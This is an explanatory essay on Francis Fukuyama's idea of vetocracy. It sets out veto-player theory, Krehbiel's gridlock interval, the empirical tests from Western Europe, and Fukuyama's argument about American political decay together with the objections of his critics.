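# Vetocracy: whether too many checks on power cause political decay

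## Checks, vetoes and state capacity: the basic ideas

Vetocracy is the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's name for a system of government in which so many people and institutions can block decisions that an elected majority seldom gets anything difficult done. He had the United States chiefly in mind, and in a 2013 essay for The American Interest, *The Decay of American Political Institutions*, he defined vetocracy as the process by which American checks and balances make "collective decision-making based on electoral majorities extremely difficult". He treats it as a case of political decay, in which an institution becomes dysfunctional because fixed ideas and entrenched actors prevent its reform. Such decay can begin while the country prospers, and Fukuyama distinguishes it from national decline.

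The word "vetocracy" is slightly older than the essay. In *American Political Dysfunction* (2011), which the same magazine ran that October, Fukuyama still wrote of "veto players". A month later "vetocracy" appeared in the headline of his Financial Times article *Oh for a democratic dictatorship and not a vetocracy* (2011), after a special congressional committee had failed to agree on how to cut the deficit. He developed the idea in a book, *Political Order and Political Decay*, in 2014. Steven Teles of Johns Hopkins University proposed the companion term "kludgeocracy" in *Kludgeocracy* (2012), a paper for the New America Foundation, and returned to it in National Affairs in 2013. A kludge, in programmers' slang, is a clumsy patch that keeps an old system working for now without replacing it. Teles thinks much American policy is an accumulation of such patches, and he partly blames the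 vetoes.

### The path of a bill

The Affordable Care Act, the health insurance reform that Congress passed in 2010 under President Barack Obama, is a useful bill to follow because it faced nearly every obstacle in the American system.

A bill starts in either chamber of Congress, the House of Representatives or the Senate, and goes first to a committee and often to a subcommittee. Most bills die there, usually because nobody in charge schedules a vote. Congress sends many ambitious bills to more than one committee, a practice called multiple referral, and each additional committee can also block the bill. Teles notes that health reform had to clear five committees. Passing a bill is easier on the House floor, where a simple majority of the 435 members is enough and the majority party can usually supply it.

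Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, whose rules allow a filibuster. Williams (2026), in *The Senate Filibuster Is a Rule, Not a Federal Law*, defines this as delaying or blocking action on a bill by extending debate or threatening to. Ending debate requires a separate vote, called cloture, which for most bills takes 60 of the 100 senators. Neither the Constitution nor any statute requires this threshold, and senators can change it without the approval of the House or the president. They have already lowered it for nominations, and Supreme Court justices and cabinet members now need only a simple majority, as Mathis (2026) explains in *Are Democrats ready to kill the filibuster?* Filibusters of ordinary legislation were once rare but are now routine, so in practice a bill usually needs 60 votes. The health bill passed the Senate in December 2009 with exactly 60, so any one of those senators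 could have blocked it. Teles makes the general point that when the minority party is united in opposition, a single member of the majority can hold up a bill.

Once both chambers have passed the same text, the president can sign it or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 House members if everybody votes (Henderson 2026, *Senate Supermajority Explained*). Obama wanted this law and signed it.

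After a law is signed, it can still stall while agencies write the rules that put it into effect, without anyone voting to block it. Congress leaves much of the detail to executive agencies, which write binding rules, and the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires them to publish each proposed rule and invite comment on it. In The American Interest, Fukuyama gives the example of the Dodd-Frank Act, the bank regulation that followed the financial crisis of 2008. Years after it passed, agencies had still not written many of the rules it called for.

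Opponents who lose in Congress can then go to court, arguing that the law breaches the Constitution or that an agency's rule goes beyond the law. Opponents of health reform did this, and in 2012 the Supreme Court upheld most of the act but let each state refuse its expansion of Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes. States run many of the programmes that Congress funds and regulates, so their reluctance can matter even when they have no formal right to refuse.

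In October 2013, more than three years after Obama signed the Affordable Care Act, House Republicans let much of the federal government shut down for lack of money as part of an effort to defund or delay the act. In *US debt* (2013), Fukuyama cited the shutdown as an example of vetocracy. The act still survived, which is a reason not to think of these stages as impassable. Teles compares them to toll booths, where the person at the barrier will usually lift it for a payment.

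### Veto players, veto points and the distance between parties

The political scientist George Tsebelis, whose work gave the subject its vocabulary, defined a veto player in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) as an individual or collective actor that must agree before the status quo can change. Some veto players are established by a constitution, such as the American president. Others emerge from politics, such as a small party that a coalition government needs to survive. A veto point is a stage in a procedure at which a proposal can be stopped, regardless of who has the power to stop it. Some American veto points come from the constitutional design, which includes a separately elected president, two legislative chambers and a federal structure. A Cato Institute commentary on Teles distinguishes these from more recent additions, such as the growing use of multiple referral, which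 sends a bill to more than one committee.

A dispute over a bill in 2026 shows why veto players and veto points need separate names. That summer Republicans held the presidency, the House and the Senate, and President Donald Trump wanted the Save America Act, which would require strict identification to vote and proof of citizenship to register. The bill stalled. Phillips (2026) reported in *The debate over ending the filibuster in the Senate* that Republicans had 53 Senate votes and every Democrat was opposed. Democrats controlled none of the three institutions whose agreement the Constitution requires, but the filibuster made them a veto player.

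In November the Democrats won both chambers. Mathis gives them 56 seats in the new Senate, and Mesa (2026), in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, cites an Associated Press estimate of about 255 in the House. Several Democrats want to abolish the filibuster once they take control in January 2027. The 60-vote requirement still stood in early December, and Truthdig's *Democrats and the Filibuster* (2026) urged the party to get rid of it. If they do, a veto point disappears and Republican senators stop being a veto player, but Trump remains one. On those figures the Democrats would be 11 votes short of an override in the Senate and about 35 short in the House, so they could send him bills but could not enact them over his veto.

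Under divided government, one party holds the presidency while another controls at least one chamber of Congress. How much this obstructs legislation depends on party polarization, or how far the two parties' members have moved apart in their views and stopped overlapping. In a 2014 talk at the Carnegie Council, Fukuyama said that the parties overlapped substantially for most of the twentieth century, including when Franklin Roosevelt and Ronald Reagan took their large legislative programmes to Congress. From the late 1980s the parties separated, and by 2014 the most liberal Republican in Congress was more conservative than the most conservative Democrat. Fukuyama objects to the combination of ideological parties with a constitution that divides power so finely, not to ideological parties in themselves, which European parliaments also have. His view is partly supported by the formal theory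 in Tsebelis's *Veto Players*, according to which policy becomes harder to change as veto players multiply or as the ideological distance between them grows.

A veto player need not care about the decision they are blocking. Senators can place a "hold" on a nomination, and in 2011 anonymous holds kept Michael McFaul from becoming ambassador to Russia, although even Republicans widely thought him qualified. Fukuyama recounts that one of the senators responsible reportedly wanted the federal government to build a facility in his state. McFaul was a friend of Fukuyama's, so Fukuyama's indignation is partly personal, but the case fairly illustrates the use of a veto as a bargaining chip.

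### Size, power on paper and the ability to act

Arguments about "strong" or "big" government tend to run together three properties that can vary separately.

A government's size is how much it taxes and spends and how many tasks it takes on. The United States has a smaller government than most rich democracies, measured by taxes and spending as a share of the economy. Teles points out that the gap narrows when regulation, lawsuits and tax breaks also count as government activity.

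Formal power is what the constitution and the laws permit a government to do. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can make or overturn any law, and its budget normally passes within a week or two. An American president's budget is a proposal that Congress rewrites over several months. This difference in formal power doesn't mean that Britain's civil servants are better at their jobs.

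That last matter is state capacity, a government's ability to carry out the tasks it has been lawfully given. Two of the cases in Fukuyama's Carnegie Council talk show how far capacity can fall short of the other two. In Nigeria, people said that the initials of NEPA, the publicly owned electricity authority, stood for "No Electric Power Anytime", and businesses bought their own generators at several times the cost. In some poor northern Indian states, a study in the late 1990s found that half of schoolteachers were being paid but not turning up to work. After a press scandal and ten years of reform, a second survey found much the same proportion absent, even though India had the schools, the budget and the legal authority. The sociologist Michael Mann drew a related distinction between "despotic" power, a ruler's freedom to decide without consulting society, and "infrastructural" power,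 the ability to put decisions into effect across a territory, which is the kind that interests Fukuyama.

State capacity is hard to measure, and Fukuyama compares several ways of doing it in *What Is Governance?* (2013). Tax collection is the usual measure, because every state must do it and it takes some competence. But the amount collected also depends on how much a state chooses to tax. The United States showed in both world wars that it could raise far more than it does in peacetime. Results such as test scores are worse measures, in his view, because pupils' families and friends affect them more than schools do. The training and professionalism of officials is a better guide. Even then, a single national score hides differences between agencies, since the same country may have both excellent and hopeless ones.

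Fukuyama adds a further ingredient, bureaucratic autonomy, by which he means the freedom of officials to use judgment in carrying out a mandate that elected politicians have set. The fewer and more general the mandates, the more autonomy officials have. Congress might tell the Pentagon to buy an advanced fighter aircraft and leave it there. It might also require contractors who create jobs in particular districts, a quota of small suppliers and a level of performance that a rival service wants. Amtrak, the national passenger railway, could in Fukuyama's opinion be profitable and efficient if Congress did not also make it serve thinly used rural routes. (Whether it *should* drop those routes is a political question, and "efficient" does not settle it.)

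Fukuyama suggests that giving officials more autonomy improves government up to a point and then makes it worse, so he draws the relation as an upside-down U. At one extreme, detailed rules leave officials no room for judgment, while at the other, officials escape political control, as the armed forces of Imperial Germany and Japan did when they took over foreign policy before the First and Second World Wars. The best level of autonomy depends on capacity, since one would want to give skilled professionals latitude and bind incompetent or corrupt appointees with rules. By Fukuyama's own estimate in 2013, officials had too little autonomy in the United States and too much in Nigeria and China. The curve is a hypothesis, and he says the data to test it did not exist for most countries.

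Gridlock and incapacity are therefore different failures. A legislature may be unable to decide while its agencies perform well, or it may pass laws easily that its agencies then carry out badly. Fukuyama's argument depends on a connection between the two, which he finds in the mandates legislatures give agencies. When many actors must consent to a law, each can add its own demands, and the agency has to serve them all. This causal claim is plausible, but a list of veto points is not enough to establish it.

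### Three institutions in tension

These ideas rest on a simple model. Fukuyama told the Carnegie Council that a modern liberal democracy needs three sets of institutions. The first is the state, which he defines, after the sociologist Max Weber, as a legitimate monopoly of force over a territory. For him, a modern state is also impersonal, meaning that it treats people as citizens whether or not they are friends or cousins of the ruler. The second is the rule of law, which exists only where the law binds the most powerful people in the country. The third is democratic accountability, the elections and other procedures that make a government serve the whole population and not just its elite.

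The state generates power and uses it. Law and accountability limit that power, and a country can have any mixture of the three. Fukuyama sees China as having a formidable state with no real rule of law and no democratic accountability. Afghanistan in 2014 had just held an election, but its state was very weak. He worries that in the United States law and accountability have crowded out the state, so that courts and legislators do work that administrators should do. He does not want to remove the constraints, and in the same talk he rejected the unconstrained power of Russia and China as an answer.

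Fukuyama wants fewer points at which government action can be blocked, but each of them has defenders. In 2011 he proposed rolling back the filibuster for routine legislation. The columnist Rich Lowry, in *The Senate Filibuster Hangs By a Thread* (2026), values the same rule because it forces the parties to compromise and stops temporary majorities from making momentous changes. Both men accurately describe the same mechanism. Counting blocked bills cannot show when a safeguard against bad action has become an inability to act, because the total includes both foolish and necessary ones. One has to know what the veto stopped, what happened instead, and whether a government with fewer vetoes would have done better.

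## Why more veto players make policy harder to change

A veto blocks a change only if its holder opposes it, so counting the vetoes in a constitution is a poor way to judge how hard its laws are to change. Tsebelis built his 2002 book around this point. He assumes that each veto player has an ideal point, the policy it would choose alone, and that it ranks every other policy by its distance from that point. The status quo stays in force until someone proposes a policy that every veto player prefers to it.

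### Policies on a line

Suppose a policy sets the share of a medical bill that patients pay themselves, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 10 (all of it). Three veto players have ideal points at 2, 5 and 8, and the present law is at 9. Each will accept anything closer to their ideal point than 9 is. *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* (Ganghof 2003) gives the rule as a formula. A player with ideal point *x*, facing a status quo *q*, accepts whatever lies between *q* and 2*x* − *q*, the point on the other side of *x* that is as far from *x* as *q* is.

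| Ideal point | Policies this player prefers to a status quo at 9 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 9 |
| 5 | 1 to 9 |
| 8 | 7 to 9 |
| 6 (possible newcomer) | 3 to 9 |
| 9.5 (possible newcomer) | 9 to 10 |

The first three players can agree only on policies between 7 and 9, a set Tsebelis calls the *winset* of the status quo. When the winset is small or empty, large changes are impossible, a condition he calls policy stability.

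If a fourth player at 6 gains a veto, the winset stays the same, because that player would accept anything from 3 to 9, which includes everything the other three could agree on. This illustrates Tsebelis's absorption rule, that a new veto player located between existing ones changes nothing. If the fourth player is at 9.5 instead, the law stays at 9, because that player wants patients to pay slightly more and the other three want them to pay less.

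The *core* is the set of policies that no proposal can beat once they are in force. With veto players at 2, 5 and 8, the core runs from 2 to 8, because any move away from a point in that range takes the policy further from the player at 2 or the player at 8. Adding a player at 9.5 extends the core to 9.5. When policies lie on a single line, the outermost players determine the core, so ten veto players spread between 2 and 8 obstruct change no more than two players at 2 and 8 would. An extra veto player never makes change easier, but often makes no difference.

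Polarization matters for the same reason. Two parties at 4 and 6 could agree to replace a law at 9 with anything between 3 and 9. If the parties move to 1 and 9, they can't agree on any change, even though the constitution is the same.

The order of play decides which policy in the winset becomes law. In the original example, if the player at 2 can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, that player will propose a policy just above 7, the lowest figure the player at 8 will accept. If the player at 8 makes the offer, the result is 8. Tsebelis argues that in the United States Congress has the advantage of making the offer, because it writes the bill and the president can only sign or veto it. In parliamentary systems the government usually has this advantage. The advantage shrinks as the winset shrinks, and disappears when nothing can pass.

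Most bills concern more than one question. With two questions, policies lie on a plane instead of a line, and each player accepts the policies inside a circle that is centred on their ideal point and passes through the status quo. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, draws the president, the House and the Senate as the corners of a triangle with the status quo inside it. Any change moves policy farther from at least one corner, so three individuals in those positions could not agree on any change.

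A chamber of Congress has many members, however, and different majorities can form within it. Tsebelis allows for this by widening the chamber's circle from a radius of *d*, the distance between the chamber's centre and the status quo, to *d* + 2*r*, where *r* is usually small and tends to shrink as the number of members with distinct views grows. The wider circles leave room for small changes but not for big ones, and he thinks this would explain why President Bill Clinton's ambitious health plan failed in the 1990s while more modest measures passed later. The triangle is only a sketch, since he did not measure anyone's position on health care.

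### The pivots in Congress

Clinton's party controlled both chambers when his plan failed. In *Pivotal Politics* (1998), the political scientist Keith Krehbiel explained how that can happen by looking at individual legislators whose votes complete a required majority.

The 100 senators can be ranked from most liberal to most conservative. A bill that moves policy to the right attracts the most conservative senators first, and it needs 60 votes to end a filibuster. The sixtieth senator from the right is therefore the filibuster pivot. If a bill moves policy away from what the president wants, its supporters must expect a veto, which takes a two-thirds majority to override. The senator who would complete that majority is the veto-override pivot.

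The Senate of 2026 shows how far apart these two can be. Republicans had 53 seats and the presidency, so a conservative bill needed seven votes from the other side, and the filibuster pivot was roughly the seventh most conservative Democrat. A liberal bill faced Trump's veto. To override it, the 47 senators outside the Republican party needed 20 Republicans, which made the twentieth most liberal Republican the override pivot. Any policy that lay between these two senators was stuck, because a move to the right lost the first and a move to the left lost the second. Krehbiel called this zone the gridlock interval. It covered the whole gap between the parties and part of each party as well, although Republicans controlled the House, the Senate and the White House. (Some budget bills escape it, because a special procedure called reconciliation lets the Senate pass them by simple majority.)

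The interval widens as the parties move apart, even under unified government and with no change in the rules. Tsebelis similarly argues that the filibuster builds divided government into the American system, because a minority party with 41 Senate seats can block ordinary legislation whoever is president. He uses this to explain why the political scientist David Mayhew found about as many significant laws under divided government as under unified government. Both models assume that legislators vote on policy alone, and both need an estimate of where the status quo lies, which is often the hardest thing to measure. For example, a new law on workplace safety may cover accident compensation, maternity leave and mental health, each previously governed by a different statute. Tsebelis concedes that in such cases researchers may be able to identify the status quo only after seeing the new law.

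### Labour laws in Western Europe

Parliamentary countries offer a more convenient test because their veto players are mostly the parties in the governing coalition, and their number changes from one government to the next. In *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, Tsebelis (1999) examined laws and decrees on working time and working conditions in fifteen West European countries between 1981 and 1991. He drew them from an International Labour Organization database and an international encyclopedia of labour law, which gave him a sample of 75 significant laws.

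For each government, he compared the number of such laws with the ideological distance between its outermost veto players, based mainly on experts' placement of parties from left to right. He controlled for how long the government had lasted and how far it differed ideologically from the one before. Governments whose veto players were further apart ideologically produced fewer significant laws, as the theory predicts.

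The effect was small, though. Ganghof calculates that the most divided government produced about one labour law fewer than a single-party government. He also points out that the relationship would not be statistically significant without four governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom. Three of those lasted unusually long and so had more time to legislate.

Tsebelis's book also finds that the total number of laws rises with the number of veto players. Countries with few veto players pass several significant laws and few minor ones, while countries with many do the reverse. A legislature that passes many laws may therefore be changing policy very little.

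A much larger test gave the theory mixed results. In *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*, Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017) coded about 5,600 social, labour, economic and tax reforms in thirteen countries over roughly twenty years from the mid-1980s. They drew the reforms from more than 1,000 country reports by the Economist Intelligence Unit and the OECD. Ideological spread had no detectable effect on the number of reforms across all governments, but it did reduce reforms in minimal winning coalitions, which would lose their majority if any party left. In these coalitions, the predicted number of reforms fell from about 21 a year to 14 as the spread went from its smallest to its largest value.

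Reform also depended on how much governments needed or wanted it. They introduced roughly a quarter more reforms in years when the economy shrank, and more when their position was far from that of their predecessors. A country can therefore look gridlocked simply because its government wants to change little. Results from other policy areas are not conclusive either. Bauer (2004) found that the simple veto player model did not explain the pattern of telecommunications reform in OECD countries.

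I would not read the larger study as a refutation.

The theory worked best for governments where it is clearest who holds a veto, which suggests that part of the problem is identifying the veto players.

### Who counts as a veto player

Some coalitions include a party whose votes they don't need. Tsebelis still counts that party as a veto player, arguing that overruling a partner is politically damaging. His critics reply that a small surplus party has little to gain by resigning, so its threats to do so are not very convincing. Minority governments raise the opposite problem, because they need votes from outside. Tsebelis generally leaves opposition parties out of his count, since a minority government in the political centre can usually find an ally on one side or the other.

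Ganghof doubts that opposition parties will support every policy they prefer to the status quo. Voters may credit the government for a successful reform, so an opposition party may demand a large improvement in policy before it helps. He expresses this as a "sacrifice ratio", which is the greatest distance a party will accept between the new policy and its ideal point, divided by the distance between the status quo and that ideal point. In Tsebelis's model the ratio is one, so a party accepts any improvement.

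In the earlier example, the players are at 2, 5 and 8 and the law is at 9. If the player at 2 has a ratio of 0.6, it will now accept only policies within 4.2 units of its position, which is 0.6 times its 7-unit distance from the status quo. It therefore rejects anything above 6.2, while the player at 8 still rejects anything below 7. No deal is possible, even though both would prefer a policy of 7.5 to the present law. Electoral rivalry can therefore produce gridlock even when the parties' policy positions are close enough to allow a deal.

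Courts are even harder to classify. Tsebelis treats a court as a veto player when it interprets the constitution, but not when it interprets an ordinary statute, because the legislature can then pass a new one. If the legislature's veto players disagree, they can't pass it, and the judges have more freedom. He expects other veto players to absorb most constitutional courts, since politicians choose judges whose positions they know. Ganghof offers German tax policy as a counterexample. Parties and judges there agreed in principle that different kinds of income should be taxed equally, but only the parties had to worry about budgets and elections, and the Constitutional Court became a crucial veto player.

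Tsebelis extends the argument to officials, who can gain freedom by exploiting disagreements among the politicians they answer to. This seems at odds with Fukuyama's complaint that American officials have too little autonomy. Tsebelis replies to a similar objection that veto players may write detailed procedures into a law while they still agree, in order to bind the agency later. Whether they do depends on the extent of their agreement. His theory is therefore compatible with either a free bureaucracy or a tightly bound one, so it supports Fukuyama's view of bureaucracy less than his view of gridlock.

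Ganghof's more general worry is circularity. A researcher who infers what the players want from what they blocked can always find a veto explanation. He concludes that Tsebelis has produced a coherent framework more than a testable theory. Angelova and colleagues partly escape this objection because they took the parties' positions from election manifestos rather than from the reforms they were trying to explain.

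For these reasons, simple rankings of countries should be treated with care. Stepan and Linz (2011), in *Comparative Perspectives on Inequality and the Quality of Democracy*, counted electoral veto players in 23 long-standing democracies with advanced economies. According to Capital & Main's summary, most have one, a few have two, Australia and Switzerland have three, and only the United States has four. Tsebelis, using different rules, gives the United States three. The United States is at or near the top on either count, which supports Fukuyama's claim that American institutions are unusually easy to obstruct.

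Stepan and Linz also found that countries with more veto players tend to have more unequal incomes, and they regard the vetoes as a major cause. The correlation is weak evidence for this because it rests on 23 countries, very few of which have more than two veto players, and because counting veto players ignores both absorption and distance. Tsebelis's theory also implies that many veto players should preserve an equal distribution of income as readily as an unequal one.

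### Deciding, and sticking to a decision

Governments can fail by changing course too easily as well as by being unable to change. The political scientists Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins, in *Political Structure and Economic Policy* (2000), distinguish a state's decisiveness, its ability to make a decision, from its resoluteness, its ability to stick to one. Adding effective vetoes makes a state less decisive but more resolute. A government that can cut a tax in a week can restore it just as quickly, so a company deciding whether to build a factory may not trust the cut. By "effective" they mean vetoes held by people with different aims, so their trade-off, like Tsebelis's theory, depends on more than the number of institutions.

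The severity of the trade-off depends on the problems a country faces. Andersson and Lindvall (2018) compare institutions that concentrate power with those that share it, using a formal model in which governments must handle both sudden crises and long-term investments. Concentrating power often works better for handling crises, while sharing it works better where investment is the main problem. The result varies with polarization and the size of the change a crisis requires, and under some conditions sharing power is better for both crises and investment.

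Tsebelis declines to say whether policy stability is good, because the answer depends on whether one likes the status quo. Public borrowing shows why he is right to be cautious, since veto players protected a bad policy in one country and a good one in another. Some economists had argued that many veto players cause large deficits, because each demands a share of the budget. Tsebelis instead expects many veto players to preserve whatever pattern already exists. He cites Italy, which had high debts and kept running high deficits, and Switzerland, which had low debts and kept its deficits low.

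A law can also get worse without anyone amending it. Suppose the three players start with a law that reimburses a fixed sum for medical care, leaving patients to pay half their bills, which is 5 on the line. Medical prices rise, the sum stays the same, and the patients' share drifts up to 7.5. The players at 2 and 5 want to repair the law, but the player at 8 blocks them because the drift has brought the policy closer to 8. All three will agree to act only when the share passes 8, and at 9 they still cannot bring it below 7. Stability most resembles Fukuyama's political decay in this situation, where conditions change, the law does less of what legislators intended, and a player with a veto is content with the result. The model can be used to identify who would block the repair, but judging whether patients are worse off at 7.5 than at 5 requires knowledge of health care.

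## Political decay: Fukuyama's argument step by step

Fukuyama took the idea of political decay from his mentor, the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who had applied it to a different problem. In a 1965 article and then in *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968), Huntington used it to explain why so many newly independent countries were unstable. Economic change was bringing new groups into politics faster than existing institutions could make room for them, and the old order broke down. Huntington argued that political institutions have a logic of their own, so a country can modernize while its government breaks down. Most American social scientists of the time believed instead that growth, democracy and social progress reinforce one another.

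Fukuyama kept this point but dropped others. In *Political Order and Political Decay* (The American Interest, 2014), he wrote that Huntington had been wrong to think that modernizing countries are the least stable, because the evidence now points to the poorest ones. He also applied the concept to the United States, a rich country with old institutions. Huntington's new states had institutions too weak to absorb change, whereas the American state may be "too institutionalized", a phrase of Fukuyama's quoted by City Journal's reviewer.

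Fukuyama and Huntington both describe a failure to adapt. Huntington defined institutions as "stable, valued, recurring patterns of behavior". He judged how developed they were by their adaptability, complexity, autonomy and coherence (Taggart, 2011, *Fukuyama on institutional development & institutional decay*). Stability makes institutions useful because people do not have to renegotiate every dealing with one another, but it also lets rules persist after the circumstances that produced them have changed.

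Fukuyama distinguishes political decay from national decline based on what he sees outside government. He told the Carnegie Council in 2014 that American companies and civic associations were still healthy and inventive, and that the best part of the United States had never been its government. He acknowledges, however, that decay and decline are related.

### Fixed ideas and entrenched insiders

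Fukuyama argues that political decay has two causes. People keep their beliefs about how the world works despite contrary evidence, and institutions create insiders who benefit from present arrangements and resist reform. In his 2014 Foreign Affairs essay, *America in decay*, he finds both causes in the history of the US Forest Service.

Gifford Pinchot built the US Forest Service in the early 1900s as a professional agency whose one basic task was to manage timber sustainably. In 1910 a fire in Idaho burned some three million acres and killed at least 85 people, and the public outcry pushed the service towards fighting fires. Its foresters did not understand that some western trees need periodic fires to regenerate. Decades of suppression let dry undergrowth build up, which made later fires larger and more destructive. The service changed its policy only in the mid-1990s. By then many people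 had built homes near the forests, and they lobbied for the firefighting to continue, even though the government could easily spend $1 million protecting a $100,000 house.

Fukuyama argues that the Forest Service deteriorated because it lost autonomy, as Congress and the courts gave it conflicting tasks without removing the old ones. His example only partly fits, because the service's mistake about fire began when it was supposedly at its best. City Journal's reviewer adds that Fukuyama idealizes Pinchot, who politicized his office and whose agency was less devoted to a single goal than Fukuyama suggests. The reviewer also questions the lesson about autonomy. Fukuyama admires an agency under one strong head whom Congress leaves alone, while American lawyers have long looked for independence in bipartisan commissions outside the president's direct control. If the early service did well because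 of Pinchot personally, its history is a poor guide to designing other agencies.

### From many vetoes to failed reform

Fukuyama does not number the steps of his argument, but it comes down to six premises:

1. The United States gives unusually many actors the power to block decisions.
2. Since the 1960s Congress and the courts have added more of these powers.
3. Polarization makes the actors use them.
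4. Institutions therefore fail to adapt to new circumstances.
5. Organized groups profit from the blockage.
6. Poor performance breeds distrust, which brings more rules and still worse performance.

To illustrate the effect of the number of blocking powers, Fukuyama again uses his favourite comparison, between the quick British budget and the slow American one. Treasury officials draft the British budget on instructions from the prime minister and cabinet, and the House of Commons approves it in a single vote. (This simplifies the procedure, since the Commons votes on a set of resolutions and then spends months on a finance bill.) In Congress, leaders build a majority through deals with individual members, so lobbyists have many members worth approaching. Lobbying one British backbencher achieves little, because the party leadership decides.

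Comparing two countries cannot show that the United States is unusual, so this premise needs wider evidence. Stepan and Linz provide some, as their count of veto players puts the United States alone at the top. But the next two countries are Australia and Switzerland, and Fukuyama praises Switzerland's democracy and Australia's success in reducing its debt. Having many veto players evidently does not condemn a country to decay. Fukuyama also concedes that vetocracy is only half the American story. Congress has delegated great power to the Federal Reserve, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, and in 2008 it appropriated $700 billion for a financial rescue largely because the Bush administration asked for it.

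The growth of blocking powers since the 1960s is easier to document. Congress passed more than two dozen major civil rights and environmental laws in the 1960s and 1970s, and it widened the right to sue instead of giving agencies clear authority to enforce them. Fukuyama also lists duties Congress has imposed on agencies, such as the nearly 500 annual reports it requires from the Pentagon. These duties take up officials' time but don't give anyone the power to stop them, and Fukuyama tends to treat such burdens and vetoes as one problem. A more serious objection concerns the reasons for the new powers. As Fukuyama acknowledges, civil rights groups went to court to get around the vetoes of segregationists, who controlled the southern states and were blocking Congress.

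Many of the checks are much older than the trouble Fukuyama describes, so he needs polarization to explain the timing. He adds that the parties have been closely matched since the 1980s. The checks made a party more attentive to minorities while it dominated, but they produce gridlock when the two parties are hostile and evenly matched.

The political scientists James Curry and Frances Lee have evidence against this. In *Non-Party Government*, they examined votes on every law enacted from 1973 to 2016, and for their book *The Limits of Party* they traced what majority parties had tried to pass in each Congress since the 1980s. According to Chicago Reference's summary of the book, today's majorities are no more or less successful than earlier ones, and bipartisan support remains the key to passing laws. Maryland Today's *Majority Party Rules Maybe Not* also reports that few significant laws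 pass on party-line votes. Curry and Lee also find the parties more cohesive than at any time in the modern era, with power concentrated in their leaders' offices. This weakens Fukuyama's explanation of the budget, which depends on leaders not controlling their members. A steady success rate does not refute him, though, because a party that expects obstruction may attempt less. Testing his claim requires measuring the problems Congress faced as well as the bills its majorities promoted.

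Of Fukuyama's premises, the claim that institutions fail to adapt most needs outside evidence, because it depends on what a less obstructed government would have done. His main example is the response to the 2008 financial crisis. He thinks the simplest and most effective remedy would have been a short law limiting the size of banks or making them hold much more capital. Congress instead passed the long and complicated Dodd-Frank Act, which he blames on the banks' lobbyists.

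City Journal's reviewer shares Fukuyama's dislike of the Dodd-Frank Act but denies that the alternatives were simple. A law to break up the banks would have to specify whether to separate their departments or divide each bank into smaller copies of itself. A capital requirement depends on difficult judgments about how risky different assets are. Even a short statute can lead to long regulations. The Volcker Rule, the part of Dodd-Frank that restricts banks' risk-taking, is only a few pages long, but regulators needed three years and nearly 1,000 pages to put it into effect. The failure to adopt Fukuyama's remedy may therefore reflect reasonable disagreement about a hard question.

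This objection is strong against the banking example but weaker against some others. Sweden and Finland adjusted their taxes and spending when their welfare states ran into crisis in the 1990s. Congress, by Fukuyama's account in 2014, had failed for several years in a row to follow its own rules for passing a budget, which is a failure regardless of one's theory of banking. This contrast does not prove that vetoes were the cause, since the two countries differ from the United States in many other ways, including higher trust in government.

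Organized groups plausibly gain from blockage, because a group that wants to keep an advantage needs only one successful veto. Fukuyama's example in 2014 was corporate tax. Many people agreed that Congress should lower the 35 per cent rate and abolish the special exemptions, but the companies with exemptions could block the reform, and he put its chance of passing close to zero. Three years later Congress cut the rate to 21 per cent, in a law that Maryland Today lists among the rare party-line successes. The vetoes did not prevent a large change, but the outcome partly supports Fukuyama, since companies got the lower rate and kept many of their exemptions.

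The main objection here is that some scholars have found no measurable shift in policy towards what lobbyists want. Fukuyama finds this implausible, given how much lobbyists spend, and says much of their work is making existing laws worse where few people are looking. He may be right, but unobserved influence is not evidence for his argument. Testing his claim would take case studies of particular rules that compare what an interest group asked for with what it received.

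### The distrust loop

Fukuyama's last premise is that poor government performance and public distrust reinforce each other. Congress gives agencies complicated and sometimes contradictory instructions, and the agencies perform badly. Citizens conclude that officials are wasteful or incompetent, and Congress responds with more detailed rules, which leave officials even less room for judgment. Distrust also makes voters unwilling to pay higher taxes, so agencies may lack the money to do better.

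Fukuyama often uses government purchasing as an example. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, which runs to hundreds of pages, governs what agencies buy, from office furniture to F-35 fighter jets. Congress wants agencies to buy cheaply and efficiently, but purchasing officers must follow detailed procedures for inviting and judging bids, and losing bidders can appeal. In a 2025 interview, Noema's *Under Trump, You ‘Petition The King’*, Fukuyama said that a federal computer system is usually obsolete by the time the contract is completed. High prices and late deliveries then look like further proof that officials need closer supervision.

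Fukuyama traces some of the purchasing rules to old corruption scandals, but others to the aim of directing contracts to small businesses and those owned by women or minorities. The rules with that aim would exist even if everybody trusted the purchasing officers. The anti-corruption rules may still prevent corruption, and judging whether their benefits outweigh their drawbacks requires an estimate of how much they prevent. Private companies buy things faster, as Fukuyama says, but they are spending their own money rather than the public's.

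The evidence is also stronger for the first half of the loop, in which poor performance lowers trust, than for the second. In Review of Democracy's *Can Democracy Deliver?* (2025), Fukuyama and the political scientist Beatriz Magaloni argue that disappointed expectations about infrastructure, security and economic opportunity feed distrust of democratic systems. To establish the second half, a researcher would have to show that legislators add more rules after trust falls, and that agencies under those rules then do worse than similar agencies without them.

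American opinion only partly fits the loop. In 2014 Fukuyama cited polls in which the armed forces and NASA were among the most admired institutions, partly because they got things done. Yet the Pentagon buys its equipment under the same procurement rules and writes the many reports to Congress. Either its successes elsewhere outweigh its purchasing troubles, or the public judges it by something else. Fukuyama also describes distrust of government as an American trait going back to the Revolution. That may explain why Americans like checks, but a trait that old cannot by itself explain why government got worse after the 1960s.

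Two critics doubt that the distrust is a mistake. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Trusting in Power, Not Concentrated Power* (2013) uses the philosopher Hannah Arendt's reading of the Constitution to argue that Americans distrust concentrated power, not power as such. On this view, the founders created many centres of power so that citizens could govern themselves locally, and part of today's trouble comes from moving too much power to Washington. The reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books argues that popular demands for control over officials are often self-defence against an elite that has shut people out of decisions. Fukuyama partly agrees about the elite, but he and the reviewer disagree about whether an official with more discretion would help solve the problem or just be another member of that elite.

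### From constitutional design to accumulated procedure

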